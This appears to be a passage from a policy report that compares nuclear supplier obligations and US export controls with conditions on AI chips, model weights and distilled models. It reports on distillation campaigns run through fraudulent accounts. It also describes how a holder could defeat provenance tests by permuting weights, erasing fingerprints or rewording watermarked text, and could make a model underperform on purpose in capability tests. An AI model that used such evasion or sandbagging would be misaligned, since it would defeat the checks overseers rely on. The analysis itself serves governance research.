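The committee was right about the evidence, but the two sides were partly arguing about different things. Friends of the Earth could be correct about the atoms without anyone having broken a rule, since Australia's agreements cover a quantity of material rather than particular atoms. *Der Spiegel* also had a point, even on Kerin's account. A batch that had been under Australian conditions was enriched above 20 per cent, and the exchange meant that Australia's consent was no longer necessary, although its full quantity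 was still under safeguards. A holder with material from several suppliers can choose whose conditions to apply to a batch it wants to use for something sensitive, and will naturally choose the supplier most likely to agree. Phantom material would have been far more serious, because an obligation has no effect if the uranium it is attached to doesn't exist.

### The shortage of unobligated uranium for tritium

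Even the United States, which the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, may use Australian-obligated material only for civil purposes. ASNO's list of forbidden uses covers nuclear weapons, military reactors, naval propulsion, depleted uranium munitions and tritium production for nuclear weapons.

The ban on tritium production has caused the most practical difficulty. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of a warhead. Half of it decays in about twelve years, so a country has to keep making more to maintain its arsenal. The United States makes it at Watts Bar, a civilian power station in Tennessee, by placing rods containing lithium among the fuel. The fuel supplies the neutrons that turn lithium into tritium, and Australia's terms count this as military use even though no uranium from the fuel goes into the warhead. The station therefore needs *unobligated* fuel,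 which carries no foreign supplier's peaceful-use condition.

Uranium mined in the United States can still acquire an obligation if it is enriched with foreign technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a separate obligation code, "LES Centrifuge Enrichment", for a plant in New Mexico that uses European centrifuges. The last large plant with American enrichment technology, at Paducah in Kentucky, closed in 2013. To obtain uranium without such obligations, the government has since relied on existing stocks, including highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme that it dilutes to make reactor fuel.

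Exchanges can help a little. If Watts Bar has obligated fuel and another station has unobligated fuel of the same kind, they can swap labels. But every label removed from one batch has to go on another that had none, so exchanges do not increase the country's total supply of unobligated uranium. The US weapons programme has had to plan around these accounting labels, although nothing physically prevents it from ignoring them. The United States has a strong reason to respect them because its power stations buy uranium and enrichment from the same suppliers.

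### Australia's accounts

ASNO recorded 238,741 tonnes of Australian-obligated nuclear material overseas at the end of 2023, about 9,400 tonnes more than two years earlier. Nearly two-thirds was depleted uranium (150,546 tonnes). Another 38,483 tonnes was natural uranium, 27,932 tonnes was inside enrichment plants and 21,547 tonnes was low-enriched uranium. Spent fuel contained 232 tonnes of plutonium.

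ASNO's table lists 11.1 tonnes of separated plutonium, the form closest to use in a weapon, but this is probably a misprint for 1.1 tonnes. The columns add up to the stated total only with the lower figure, which is also closer to the 1.5 tonnes recorded two years before. Even small clerical errors matter because the obligation is visible only in the accounts. Here, the 10-tonne difference would be enough for about 1,250 bombs at eight kilograms each, the amount used in the estimates for Tarapur.

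ASNO checks its partners' annual reports against shipping documents and its own calculations of how much material each process should lose, consume or produce. It raises differences with the foreign regulator, sometimes in person. ASNO's *Output 1.3* explains that Australia was tracking slightly less than the 231,226 tonnes of uranium it had exported under its agreements because reactors had split some of the atoms into lighter elements that cannot be used in a weapon.

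Other discrepancies require a physical check. In March 2024, a driver carrying Australian uranium overseas stopped for a break and found a seal broken and the container door open. ASNO worked with the relevant regulator, which confirmed that nothing was missing.

The office is also trying to reduce clerical errors in the present process, which takes a lot of labour. In 2023 it began working with several partners on a common report format that computers could eventually read.

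### What the accounts depend on

All of this works because uranium and plutonium do not multiply by themselves. A reactor turns some of one into the other and destroys some of both, but physics predicts roughly how much, so a supplier can tell whether a partner's figures are plausible. The accounts also need regular stocktaking, since errors and thefts would otherwise build up unnoticed. (AI chips keep their serial numbers, so a chip registry would need stocktaking but no rules for mixing.)

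The system's weakest point is that it depends on record-keepers to cooperate. An IAEA inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but only the records of the two governments and the operator show whether it is under Australian conditions. If a recipient stopped reporting to its supplier but kept admitting the IAEA, inspectors could still confirm that all the country's declared material was there, but not how much of it was under the supplier's conditions.

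Governments usually settle the details of this record-keeping in a separate *administrative arrangement*. Australia and India signed one in July 2026 to enable uranium exports, more than a decade after their main agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Australia agrees to export uranium to India* (2026). Britain's promises to its suppliers are public, but it does not publish its administrative arrangements, so outsiders cannot see exactly how it accounts for the material.

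After an exit, the supplier would have the last agreed balance and the principle of equivalence, which would prevent the recipient from escaping its obligations by mixing the material or claiming that the original atoms had gone. The balance would become less reliable each year, at a rate that depends on the material. Australia has banned uranium transfers to Russia since 2014, yet ASNO still listed Australian-obligated depleted uranium there at the end of 2023. ASNO's figures draw on partners' reports and other information it holds, so the entry doesn't prove that Russia was still reporting. That may not matter much for depleted uranium, since most of it sits in storage for decades and even an old figure is probably close. A figure of the same age for plutonium at a working reprocessing plant would be almost useless.

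## How far do obligations reach into things made with a supplied item?

Australia exports natural uranium, but its nuclear material accounts also include the plutonium that foreign reactors have made from it. A condition that covered only the supplied uranium would leave out the plutonium, which matters most for a bomb. Suppliers therefore extend their conditions to derived products, but it is harder to say how far those conditions can extend when the product is a second factory or an AI model.

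### From fuel to factories

The shortest extension of an obligation is from supplied material to whatever a reactor makes from it. Conditions on supplied equipment can also extend to material used in it. For example, if a country loads Russian enriched fuel into an American reactor, the safeguards guarantee in the U.S. Code applies to the fuel and to all the plutonium it yields.

Equipment therefore gives its supplier a larger claim than material does. If two countries each supplied half of a reactor's fuel, each would normally have conditions on half the plutonium. The reactor's supplier has conditions on all of it, because the reactor produced all of it.

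Conditions reach furthest when they cover plants that the recipient builds itself using supplied know-how. A country that used sensitive American technology to build a plant could owe the United States duties over that plant, even if it contained no American parts.

A supplier can also make some conditions reach further than others. In 1975 West Germany was about to sell Brazil technology for most stages of the nuclear fuel cycle, and American officials asked what controls would apply. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State*, West Germany replied that it planned no controls on plutonium beyond IAEA safeguards and a right to approve re-export. Inspectors would monitor the plutonium, but Brazil would apparently not need German consent to separate it.

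### The same-type presumption

The German-Brazilian deal made it hard to prove that a later plant was copied from supplied technology. Someone who has read the drawings of an enrichment plant can draw up plans for another, and the second plant will have no serial number linking it to the first. Brazil could have built such a plant and called it a national design.

The two governments signed their cooperation agreement in June 1975. The answer to the problem of proof came in a separate safeguards agreement with the IAEA in February 1976, and the United Nations (1976) published both texts. The safeguards agreement prohibits any military or explosive use of plants built with transferred know-how, or of nuclear material made in them, including later generations of material. Article 3 then makes it easier to show that a plant belongs in this group:

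1. When West Germany first transfers know-how in a listed field, such as enrichment, reprocessing or reactor manufacture, it sends the IAEA a description of it.
2. For twenty years after that, the agreement treats any Brazilian plant based on "essentially the same" physical or chemical process as a plant built with German know-how.
3. Brazil must report the plant to the IAEA, which adds it to the inventory of items under the agreement. If Brazil doesn't report it and West Germany thinks it should, the two must consult and tell the agency of any disagreement.

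The twenty-year limit applies only to the presumption. A plant built in the twenty-first year would still come under the agreement if it used German know-how, but somebody would have to show that it did.

Other suppliers adopted the idea in their first common guidelines, which the IAEA circulated in *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978). These covered only enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants, but they were stricter in two ways. The period was "at least 20 years" and began when the first plant started up, which could be a decade after the drawings arrived. The presumption was also "conclusive", so a recipient could not rebut it even with good evidence that its own engineers had invented everything. This could be unfair to an honest recipient, but it spared the IAEA from investigating where each engineer's ideas came from.

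An annex listed what counted as the same type. All gas centrifuge plants counted as one type, for example, and all plants that used solvents to reprocess fuel counted as another. The test was easy to apply, but a recipient could avoid it by choosing a different process. West Germany was supplying Brazil with jet-nozzle enrichment, which separates isotopes by forcing gas around a sharp curve. Brazil's secret enrichment programme in the 1980s used centrifuges, so a presumption about jet nozzles did not cover it. Some suppliers also could not apply the rule immediately. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland told the IAEA in 1978 that they did not yet have the laws to implement the guidelines on technology in full.

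The suppliers' guidelines still contained the presumption in March 2000, as the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States* (2000) shows. It had been removed by May 2003, according to the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States* (2003). A letter from Norway to the IAEA lists the deletion among other amendments. The phrase "same type" remained in a rule that requires the supplier's consent before a recipient passes on sensitive plants derived from what it received.

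Suppliers probably dropped the presumption because they no longer needed it in ordinary cases. Since 1992 they had generally required comprehensive safeguards, which apply to a plant whoever designed it. But if the recipient leaves the NPT and those safeguards end, a plant's origin matters again. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) still provide for the return of "transferred and derived" items if verification fails. Without the presumption, a supplier that invoked this clause against a locally built plant would have to prove where the design came from after the recipient had stopped cooperating.

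A protocol of October 1998, listed with the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 26 February 1976*, suspended safeguards under the German-Brazilian agreement. By then all Brazil's nuclear plants had been under full IAEA safeguards for several years, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Because the protocol suspended the agreement's safeguards rather than ending them, they could presumably resume if the full safeguards lapsed. The presumption would be of little use by now, because its twenty years ran from the first German transfers and expired long ago, but the duty itself would remain.

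### The same chain in AI

A model trained on supplied chips is in roughly the same position as plutonium made in a supplied reactor, because the chips are equipment and the model's weights are what they produce.

Developers often *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a particular job. This produces a new set of weights derived from the old one, so if a supplier provided the original weights, the fine-tuned model is a modified copy of the supplied item. This link is closer than any in the nuclear chain, since even reprocessing a fuel rod doesn't leave the original rod intact.

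In *distillation*, a developer puts many questions to one model, usually called the teacher, and trains another, the student, on the answers. This transfers information about how to respond but none of the teacher's weights, so distillation resembles the transfer of know-how more than the transfer of material.

The 1978 guidelines excluded publicly available technical data. Any rule on distillation would need a similar exception, because people post AI-written text on the web and developers train models on web text. Without one, a condition attached to all of a model's output would soon apply to models whose developers had never dealt with the supplier.

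### Three rules for one model

Suppose a company trains model A with 100 units of computing, 40 on supplied chips and 60 on its own. It then fine-tunes A into model B, using another 5 units on its own chips. Finally, it distils B into a smaller model, C, using 5 units to generate B's answers and 15 to train C, again on its own chips. B's answers make up 30 per cent of C's training text. The supply agreement forbids military use of the chips and of anything derived from them.

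The supplied share is 40 per cent for A and about 38 per cent for B (40 units out of 105). For C there are at least three defensible answers. Counting only the 20 units the company spent directly on C, none of them on supplied chips, gives zero. Counting all the computing behind C, including what went into A and B, gives 40 units out of 125, or 32 per cent. Counting by training text gives 30 per cent of B's 38 per cent, or about 11 per cent.

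| Model | Any use of supplied chips triggers the condition | Condition covers only the supplied share | Condition covers the whole model above 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the original | All of A | 40 per cent of A | All of A |
| B, fine-tuned | All of B | 38 per cent of B | All of B |
| C, distilled | All of C, if the rule extends to outputs | 0, 11 or 32 per cent of C | All of C or none, depending on the method |

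Applying a supplier's conditions to a share of the material works well for plutonium. If the conditions cover 40 per cent of a 100-kilogram stock, the holder can put any 40 kilograms in a separate vault, admit inspectors to it and use the other 60 kilograms as its other obligations allow.

Nobody can separate the part of model A that came from the supplied chips. Training adjusts the same weights repeatedly, so the computing on those chips affected all of them, as did the rest of the computing. Removing 40 per cent of the weights would probably break the model, and it would not free the rest from the conditions. An army that planned an air strike with the model would be using all of it, so a ban on military use has to apply to the whole model or not at all. A percentage share could still divide something countable, such as the revenue from the model.

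The any-use rule avoids this difficulty and matches the treatment of plutonium from a supplied reactor, but it reaches too far. One supplied chip in a data centre of ten thousand would bring the whole model under the condition, although the model would have been much the same without that chip. If five suppliers had such rules, each would have a claim on the entire model, and the developer would have to follow the strictest terms on every point. Buyers would have a strong reason to keep the supplier's chips away from their most valuable work, or to buy from someone else. American export law already makes a similar claim over some foreign-made goods through the foreign direct product rule.

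A threshold is less neat in principle but more workable. A limit of 25 per cent would exclude trivial uses but cover A. The company could still avoid it by planning the run differently, with 24 units on supplied chips and 76 on its own, or by later training A for slightly more than 60 further units on other chips, which would bring the supplied share below the limit. A threshold set as an amount of computing, say 30 units on supplied chips, would prevent this dilution, since later training cannot reduce the 40 units that went into A. It would also cover a run of 200 units that used supplied chips for 40 of them, which the 25 per cent limit would miss. A company could still avoid the condition by using fewer than 30 supplied units, though the supplier may be content with that.

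B is a modified copy of A, so a sensible rule would cover B whenever it covers A, and there is little need for the arithmetic. C is the hard case because the three counting methods measure different things, and no measurement can show that one of them is right.

### Can anyone tell where a model came from?

Any such rule needs evidence, and after an exit the holder may not provide its training records. Several techniques examine the models themselves to try to establish whether one descends from another. They cannot show which chips a developer used, because a model trained on supplied chips would look the same if the developer had trained it on others.

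An inspector with the weights of both models can compare them directly. Training normally starts from random numbers, so the weights of two separately trained models wouldn't be expected to match position by position, while a fine-tuned copy's weights usually stay close to its parent's. A holder can hide a simple match by rearranging the model's internal units, which changes the order of the weights but not the model's answers. A good test therefore compares features that rearrangement doesn't change. The longer the copy is trained, the further its weights move from the parent's and the weaker the evidence becomes. A distilled model's weights usually don't match the parent's, because its training started from different ones.

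Without the weights, the inspector can put the same questions to both models and see how often they agree. To interpret the result, the inspector also needs to know how often unrelated models agree, since models that learned from the same web pages can agree often. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of derived models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of unrelated ones. Of 1,000 models, 20 of them derived, it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag about 10. More than a third of the flags would be false, which is tolerable if the inspector uses them to request training records but not to impose penalties.

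A supplier can prepare the evidence before delivery by planting a *fingerprint*, which means training the model to give an odd, fixed answer to a secret question that no ordinary user would ask. If a suspected copy gives the same answer, it is very unlikely to have learned it by chance. But because the model learned the fingerprint through training, later training can erase it, particularly if the holder discovers the question. The supplier also reveals the question the first time it uses the fingerprint as proof in public.

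For distillation, the closest equivalent is a *watermark* in the teacher's answers. The teacher uses a secret key to favour certain words, too slightly for a reader to notice. A student trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference, which a statistical test can then detect in a large sample of the student's writing. Rewording the answers before training or mixing in other text weakens the trace. A developer might also innocently collect watermarked text from the web and train a model that shows some of the trace, so the test is better at showing that a student was trained on the teacher's text than at identifying who took that text from the teacher.

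A negative result from any of these tests proves little, since a determined holder has the model and time to alter it. The tests are probably most useful against unaltered or lightly altered copies.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

The question of whether obligations extend to derived products became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying the abilities of its Claude models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of the company's terms of service and regional restrictions. It also acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate method that leading developers routinely use on their own models.

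On 8 September three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, widened the accusation to six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew. It alleges, for instance, that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The companies allegedly hid behind resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations".

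The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees. That does not address the complaint about fake accounts, which concerns how the companies got the answers. The American case is weaker on what the answers contributed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how far China's AI sector depends on distillation.

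Counting exchanges would not show how much a stronger model contributed to a student model. If each of the 16 million exchanges ran to 1,000 *tokens* (the pieces of words that models process), they would total 16 billion. Large models train on many trillions of tokens, so the exchanges would make up well under 1 per cent of the training data. Yet a small set of worked solutions from a stronger model can teach a student model far more than the same amount of ordinary web text, so that share might badly understate the stronger model's contribution.

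A rule on derived products would need to identify the exact version of each product. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1 came out, so it cannot have contributed to that version. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. A developer can query that model on its own machines without opening an account or leaving any record with OpenAI.

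Suppliers have also turned to prevention. The agencies advise American companies to watch for suspicious patterns of use and, when they suspect distillation, to subtly alter their models' answers so that the student learns less. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. These methods protect only future answers, because those already taken can't be recalled. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, also notes that it is harder to stop a company from buying other people's conversations with a model. The buyer may never have agreed to the developer's terms, which is the same problem nuclear suppliers face with smuggled goods.

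### Does a derived obligation ever end?

A critic might object that conditions on derived products have no natural end. If product B inherits the conditions on the supplied item A used to make it, and product C inherits them from B, then anything the company makes from C will inherit them too. In twenty years, a large part of the industry could owe duties to suppliers that no longer exist.

Nuclear agreements only partly resolve this objection. Material leaves safeguards once it is consumed, diluted or irrecoverable. Under the German-Brazilian agreement, equipment left the inventory when it was used up, beyond recovery or no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity. The negotiators set no such end point for the duty attached to know-how, though they put a time limit on the presumption. Under Article 28, the agreement would end once the inventories were empty but resume "forthwith"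 if either country later built or operated a plant with the other's know-how.

The physical stopping points transfer badly to models:

- Consumption has no equivalent, since running a model does not use it up. A holder can delete the weights but cannot prove that it kept no copy.
- Dilution makes uranium less useful for a bomb. Further training on other chips dilutes a model's ancestry, but it often makes the model more capable, so the condition would lapse just as the model became more dangerous.
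- Irrecoverability could apply if the only copy were encrypted and the key destroyed. Here too, an inspector would have to take the holder's word that it was the only copy.

An age limit would be much simpler to apply. The parties could agree that conditions on a model and its fine-tuned versions end five years after the original model was trained. But age is a poor guide to danger, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2031.

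Ending the condition once others have overtaken the model's capability fits the purpose better. When anyone can download an equally capable model without conditions, restricting the old one achieves very little. This resembles the test of whether nuclear equipment is still usable for anything relevant, and the exclusion of public technical data. Comparing models is difficult, because a model that is mediocre overall may still be unusually good at one dangerous task, and its holder could deliberately make it perform badly in a test. The supplier would also have a commercial reason to deny that anyone had caught up. An outside body would have to choose the tests before delivery, while both sides still wanted the deal.

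Such a rule could borrow the German-Brazilian division between duty and proof. The duty would cover the trained model and its modified copies until freely available models overtook them. For a year or two, a company that had access to the supplied model and released a similar one could be presumed to have distilled it, unless its training records showed otherwise. This presumption could not rest on a shared technical process, as the nuclear version did, because most leading language models use the same basic design and nearly all of them would match.

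## How do re-export rules follow goods abroad without the recipient state's consent?

Brazil owed duties over plants copied from German know-how because it had signed an agreement that created those duties. American export law imposes similar duties over goods in other countries, including goods that foreign companies made there, without the consent of those countries' governments. Those governments therefore have no agreement to withdraw from. The duties bind any person or company that has the item, even a third or fourth owner who has never dealt with an American.

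The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs this system under the Export Administration Regulations, which apply mainly to dual-use goods, software and technology.

### What is "subject to" the regulations

Lawyers call an item "subject to" the regulations if BIS has authority over it. BIS's *Part 734* gives that status to:

- everything in the United States, even goods passing through on their way between two other countries;
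- all American-origin items, wherever they are;
- foreign-made items that contain enough controlled American content;
- certain foreign-made items produced with American technology or software, or in plants that depend on it.

Goods of American origin keep that status under American export regulations, however old they are and however often they are resold. If a German factory bought a machine tool from Ohio in 2005 and sells it to a Turkish company today, the sale is a re-export under American law. The regulations can also apply to a sale to another German company, because they cover a change of user or use within one country. They do not cover published information.

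Whether a re-export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the purpose, and most ordinary goods can go to most places without one. But BIS can add a licence requirement while the goods are already abroad, a power Congress did not have over the older nuclear cooperation agreements. In November 2026 BIS did this for advanced AI chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, exempting companies with American headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Malaysian company that bought such chips freely in 2024 may now need an American licence to sell them to another Malaysian company.

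### The de minimis calculation

A foreign product with a few American parts may be exempt from the regulations under the *de minimis* rule if its controlled American content makes up a small enough share of its value. The maker calculates this share using fair market prices for both the content and the finished product. Content is "controlled" if it would need an American licence to go to the same destination on its own, so the amount in the same product can vary by destination.

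For most destinations, a foreign-made item is exempt from American re-export rules if controlled American content makes up 25 per cent or less of its value. For a few countries under the strictest American controls, such as Iran, the limit is 10 per cent. Some content has no exempt amount. A foreign-made item with any American part from the main military categories is subject to the rules if it is going to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

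Suppose a German company makes a measuring instrument worth 100,000 dollars. It contains American sensors worth 18,000 dollars, which would need a licence to go to either India or Iran.

| Destination | Controlled share | Limit | Subject to the regulations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 18,000 / 100,000 = 18 per cent | 25 per cent | No |
| Iran | 18,000 / 100,000 = 18 per cent | 10 per cent | Yes |

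The company can sell to India without asking BIS. If it cut the price to 60,000 dollars, the American share would rise to 30 per cent, and American rules would apply to the Indian sale too. Replacing 8,000 dollars' worth of American sensors with European ones would lower the share to exactly 10 per cent, and this test would no longer bring the Iranian sale under American rules. Foreign manufacturers therefore have a lasting reason to design American parts out of their products.

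American rules apply to the whole instrument or not at all, whereas the accounts for uranium are proportional. A 5 per cent American share in an instrument usually has no effect, while a 26 per cent share brings the whole instrument under the rules.

### The foreign direct product rule

The de minimis calculation includes what is inside a product but excludes the technology and source code a company used to design or make it. A chip from a Taiwanese factory that uses American machines may therefore have no American content under this calculation.

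BIS closes this gap with the *foreign direct product rule*, which has several versions. Nearly all of them have two parts, and an item must meet both:

1. The item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or it comes from a plant in which some essential equipment is such a product. Testing equipment can be enough.
2. The item is going to a specified place, user or use.

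The version that BIS designed for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, depends on who the customer is. The licence requirement dates from August 2020, according to BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*. It applies to companies with a "footnote 1" mark on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and organisations that face special licence requirements. The requirement has two conditions. The first is that the maker used listed American technology for electronics, computers or telecommunications, directly or through its equipment. The second is that the seller knows that a marked company is a party to the deal, or that the item will go into that company's products or help to make them.

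TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, needed an American licence to deliver a phone chip that Huawei had designed in China if TSMC made it with American equipment of a listed type. This applied even if the chip contained no American parts and never entered the United States. This version of the rule did not cover a similar chip made in the same factory for a European company. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. The training guide *understanding the foreign direct product rule* describes how BIS used the same approach in 2022 against Chinese organisations involved in advanced computing.

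The advanced-computing version depends on the product, covering the most powerful AI chips, computers that contain them and some related technology, if the maker used listed American technology or equipment. The destination can be anywhere, so the second part of the test excludes almost nothing. The rule matters because Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has most of its chips made in Taiwan. Without the rule, many would move between foreign countries as foreign-made goods with little controlled American content. BIS kept the worldwide scope in November 2026, though whether a particular shipment needs a licence depends on other rules.

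### Model weights made abroad

In January 2025, the Biden administration extended the same approach to AI models. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It also created a new control on the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

The new control covered weights produced outside the United States, in effect treating a data centre as the plant and the trained model as its product. If the data centre's essential equipment included AI chips subject to the regulations, the regulations also applied to the weights, wherever they went. An Indian company that trained such a model in Mumbai could have needed American permission to send it to Brazil, even if no American had worked on it.

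The rule settled some of the questions that any condition on derived products raises. A note to it expressly covered fine-tuned weights and weights compressed by storing the numbers less precisely. The rule did not mention distillation or set a minimum share for the American chips. It required the equipment to be "essential" to production, which would probably have excluded a handful of American chips in a large data centre but not a share of 40 per cent.

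It is unknown how BIS would have applied these terms. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but the weights provision stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the rule and stated that the government had never enforced it. It also removed the separate classification for model weights, so American export law no longer has a special control on weights trained abroad on American chips.

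BIS needed no foreign government's agreement to adopt the weights control or to drop it. This is a weakness for anyone who wants a lasting condition, because a duty under export law can outlast any falling-out with the recipient but may end after an election in the supplier state.

### The affiliates rule

Companies on the Entity List can also try to avoid its restrictions by buying through subsidiaries with other names. BIS responded in September 2025 with the *affiliates rule*, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies hold a combined stake of 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly. For example, a firm is covered if one listed company owns 30 per cent of it and another owns 25 per cent.

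The effect is even stronger when combined with the Huawei version of the direct product rule. If an ordinary listed company owns 45 per cent of a firm and a company with the footnote 1 mark owns 5 per cent, their combined stake reaches 50 per cent. The footnote 1 restrictions would then apply to the whole firm, because one of its listed owners has the mark.

BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. The rule will then return unless BIS acts again. For now, a company that sells to an unlisted subsidiary does not have the extra duties, but one that signs a two-year supply contract has to plan for them.

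### How the United States enforces rules abroad

American law allows prison sentences of up to twenty years for wilful violations. BIS can also impose civil fines of several hundred thousand dollars per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more.

The largest standalone fine BIS has imposed concerned foreign-made goods. Seagate, an American-run maker of hard drives, kept selling to Huawei after August 2020, though its only two competitors had stopped. Over about a year it shipped more than 7.4 million drives, worth about 1.1 billion dollars. Seagate said the rule did not cover the drives. BIS argued that it did because of the equipment used to make them, and in April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay 300 million dollars. Toshiba, a Japanese company and one of the two competitors, had given up the same business without being fined.

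Many foreign companies have more to fear from losing American supplies than from a fine. BIS can issue a *denial order*, which bars a company from taking part in transactions involving anything subject to the regulations. ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, admitted in 2017 that it had illegally shipped American equipment to Iran. BIS suspended a denial order as part of the settlement, then activated it in April 2018 after finding that ZTE had made false statements. Within a month ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped, because its products depended on American chips and software. BIS lifted the order that July, after ZTE had paid another $1 billion and placed $400 million in escrow.

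BIS can also put pressure on governments. Under its November 2026 rule, which also restricts remote access to chips, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, or a lower status in the American export control system.

The recipient state's consent matters again when American officials want to inspect the goods. American law authorises BIS to check goods overseas after delivery, but its officials must act consistently with the host country's laws as far as possible. They can't enter a Chinese data centre just because its chips are subject to American regulations. If the host government keeps them out, BIS has to rely on shipping records, informants and companies that want to keep their licences.

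### The Siberian pipeline and the objection from international law

A state may normally regulate what happens on its own territory and what its own nationals do abroad. If a French company sells French-made equipment to Russia, neither ground gives the United States authority over the sale. Critics object that technology has no nationality, so its American origin cannot give the United States authority over a French company's conduct.

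European governments objected to American re-export rules in 1982, when the Soviet Union was building a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to equipment made abroad by foreign subsidiaries of American companies and by independent foreign companies that used American technology under licence. Some of those companies had signed their contracts before the restrictions.

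The European Community protested that the measures violated international law. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver compressors it had already built for the pipeline. The United States responded by cutting the subsidiary off from American goods and technology. Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to forbid several companies from complying with the American ban. In September a Dutch court ordered Sensor Nederland, an American-owned Dutch company, to deliver seismic equipment intended for the Soviet Union. The court found no basis in international law for applying the American rules to a Dutch company in that case. Reagan lifted the ban in November.

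No international court ruled on the dispute, so it left no binding answer. It did show that a company will usually obey a direct order from the government that controls its factories. Washington also needed the Europeans as allies, an advantage few recipients of American technology have.

Britain's 1980 Act is an example of a *blocking statute*, a law that forbids companies to comply with certain foreign laws. The European Union adopted one in 1996, aimed mainly at American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and China issued its own rules in 2021. A company that does business both in the United States and under a blocking statute still faces a conflict, because obeying one law is no excuse for breaking the other. It can often avoid the problem by finding a commercial reason not to make the sale, which a blocking statute can do little to prevent.

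### The American reply

American officials have long argued that nobody has a right to American technology, so the United States may set terms for those who choose to use it. In 1982 they could point to licence contracts in which foreign companies had promised to follow American export rules. They also argue that a state has a right to protect its security, which re-exports can harm. If a buyer in one country could freely send a controlled chip to another country, restricting the original export would achieve very little.

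This reply is persuasive for American-made goods whose buyer accepted the terms, but weaker when the rules change later. A chipmaker that bought American machines in 2015 knew it needed permission to resell them, but it could hardly have agreed to a 2020 rule limiting which customers it could use them to serve. A clause promising to follow American export rules "as amended" would help, although a company that signed it would be accepting conditions that nobody has written yet. The security argument does not depend on consent, but it has no obvious limit, because any large state could make the same claim about a material or machine that other countries need.

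### China's version

China extended its export rules to goods abroad in October 2025, with new controls on rare earths, a group of seventeen metals used in strong magnets, chips and weapons. The controls applied to overseas products made with Chinese rare earths. Listed foreign-made products were covered if those materials reached 0.1 per cent of their value. The United States had long used this form of control on semiconductors, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The Chinese rules also covered some products made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, much like the American direct product rule.

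A listed product worth 100,000 dollars would have come under Chinese control if it contained 100 dollars' worth of Chinese rare earths. The ordinary American rule would cover the same product only if it contained more than 25,000 dollars' worth of controlled content. American officials objected that China was trying to control the world's supply chains, a complaint close to the one Europeans had made to Washington in 1982. The Chinese threshold was low, but the United States has no minimum for some military parts, and its direct product rule can apply to a chip with no American content. The two countries disagree more about where to set the limits than about whether a supplier may set them.

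Both governments have since used the rules as bargaining chips. After talks with Washington, China suspended the October controls for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). BIS has suspended the affiliates rule to the same date. China's separate April 2025 controls on seven other rare earths remain in force.

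### When the recipient no longer needs the market

Huawei had lost most of its access to American technology by 2020. In 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip from SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. SMIC's plants contained American machines, so the footnote 1 rule probably covered the chip, and SMIC probably needed a licence to deliver it. But SMIC had been on the Entity List since 2020 and was buying Chinese machines where it could. The legal duty remained, but the United States had little left to withhold from either company.

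In May 2025 BIS warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend AI chips, in any country, risked breaking American rules, because Huawei had probably obtained the chips in violation of those rules. China's commerce ministry replied that companies which acted on the warning might break Chinese law. A Chinese company without American customers or suppliers could safely ignore BIS, but doing so was risky for a data centre in the Gulf that also wanted Nvidia's next chips.

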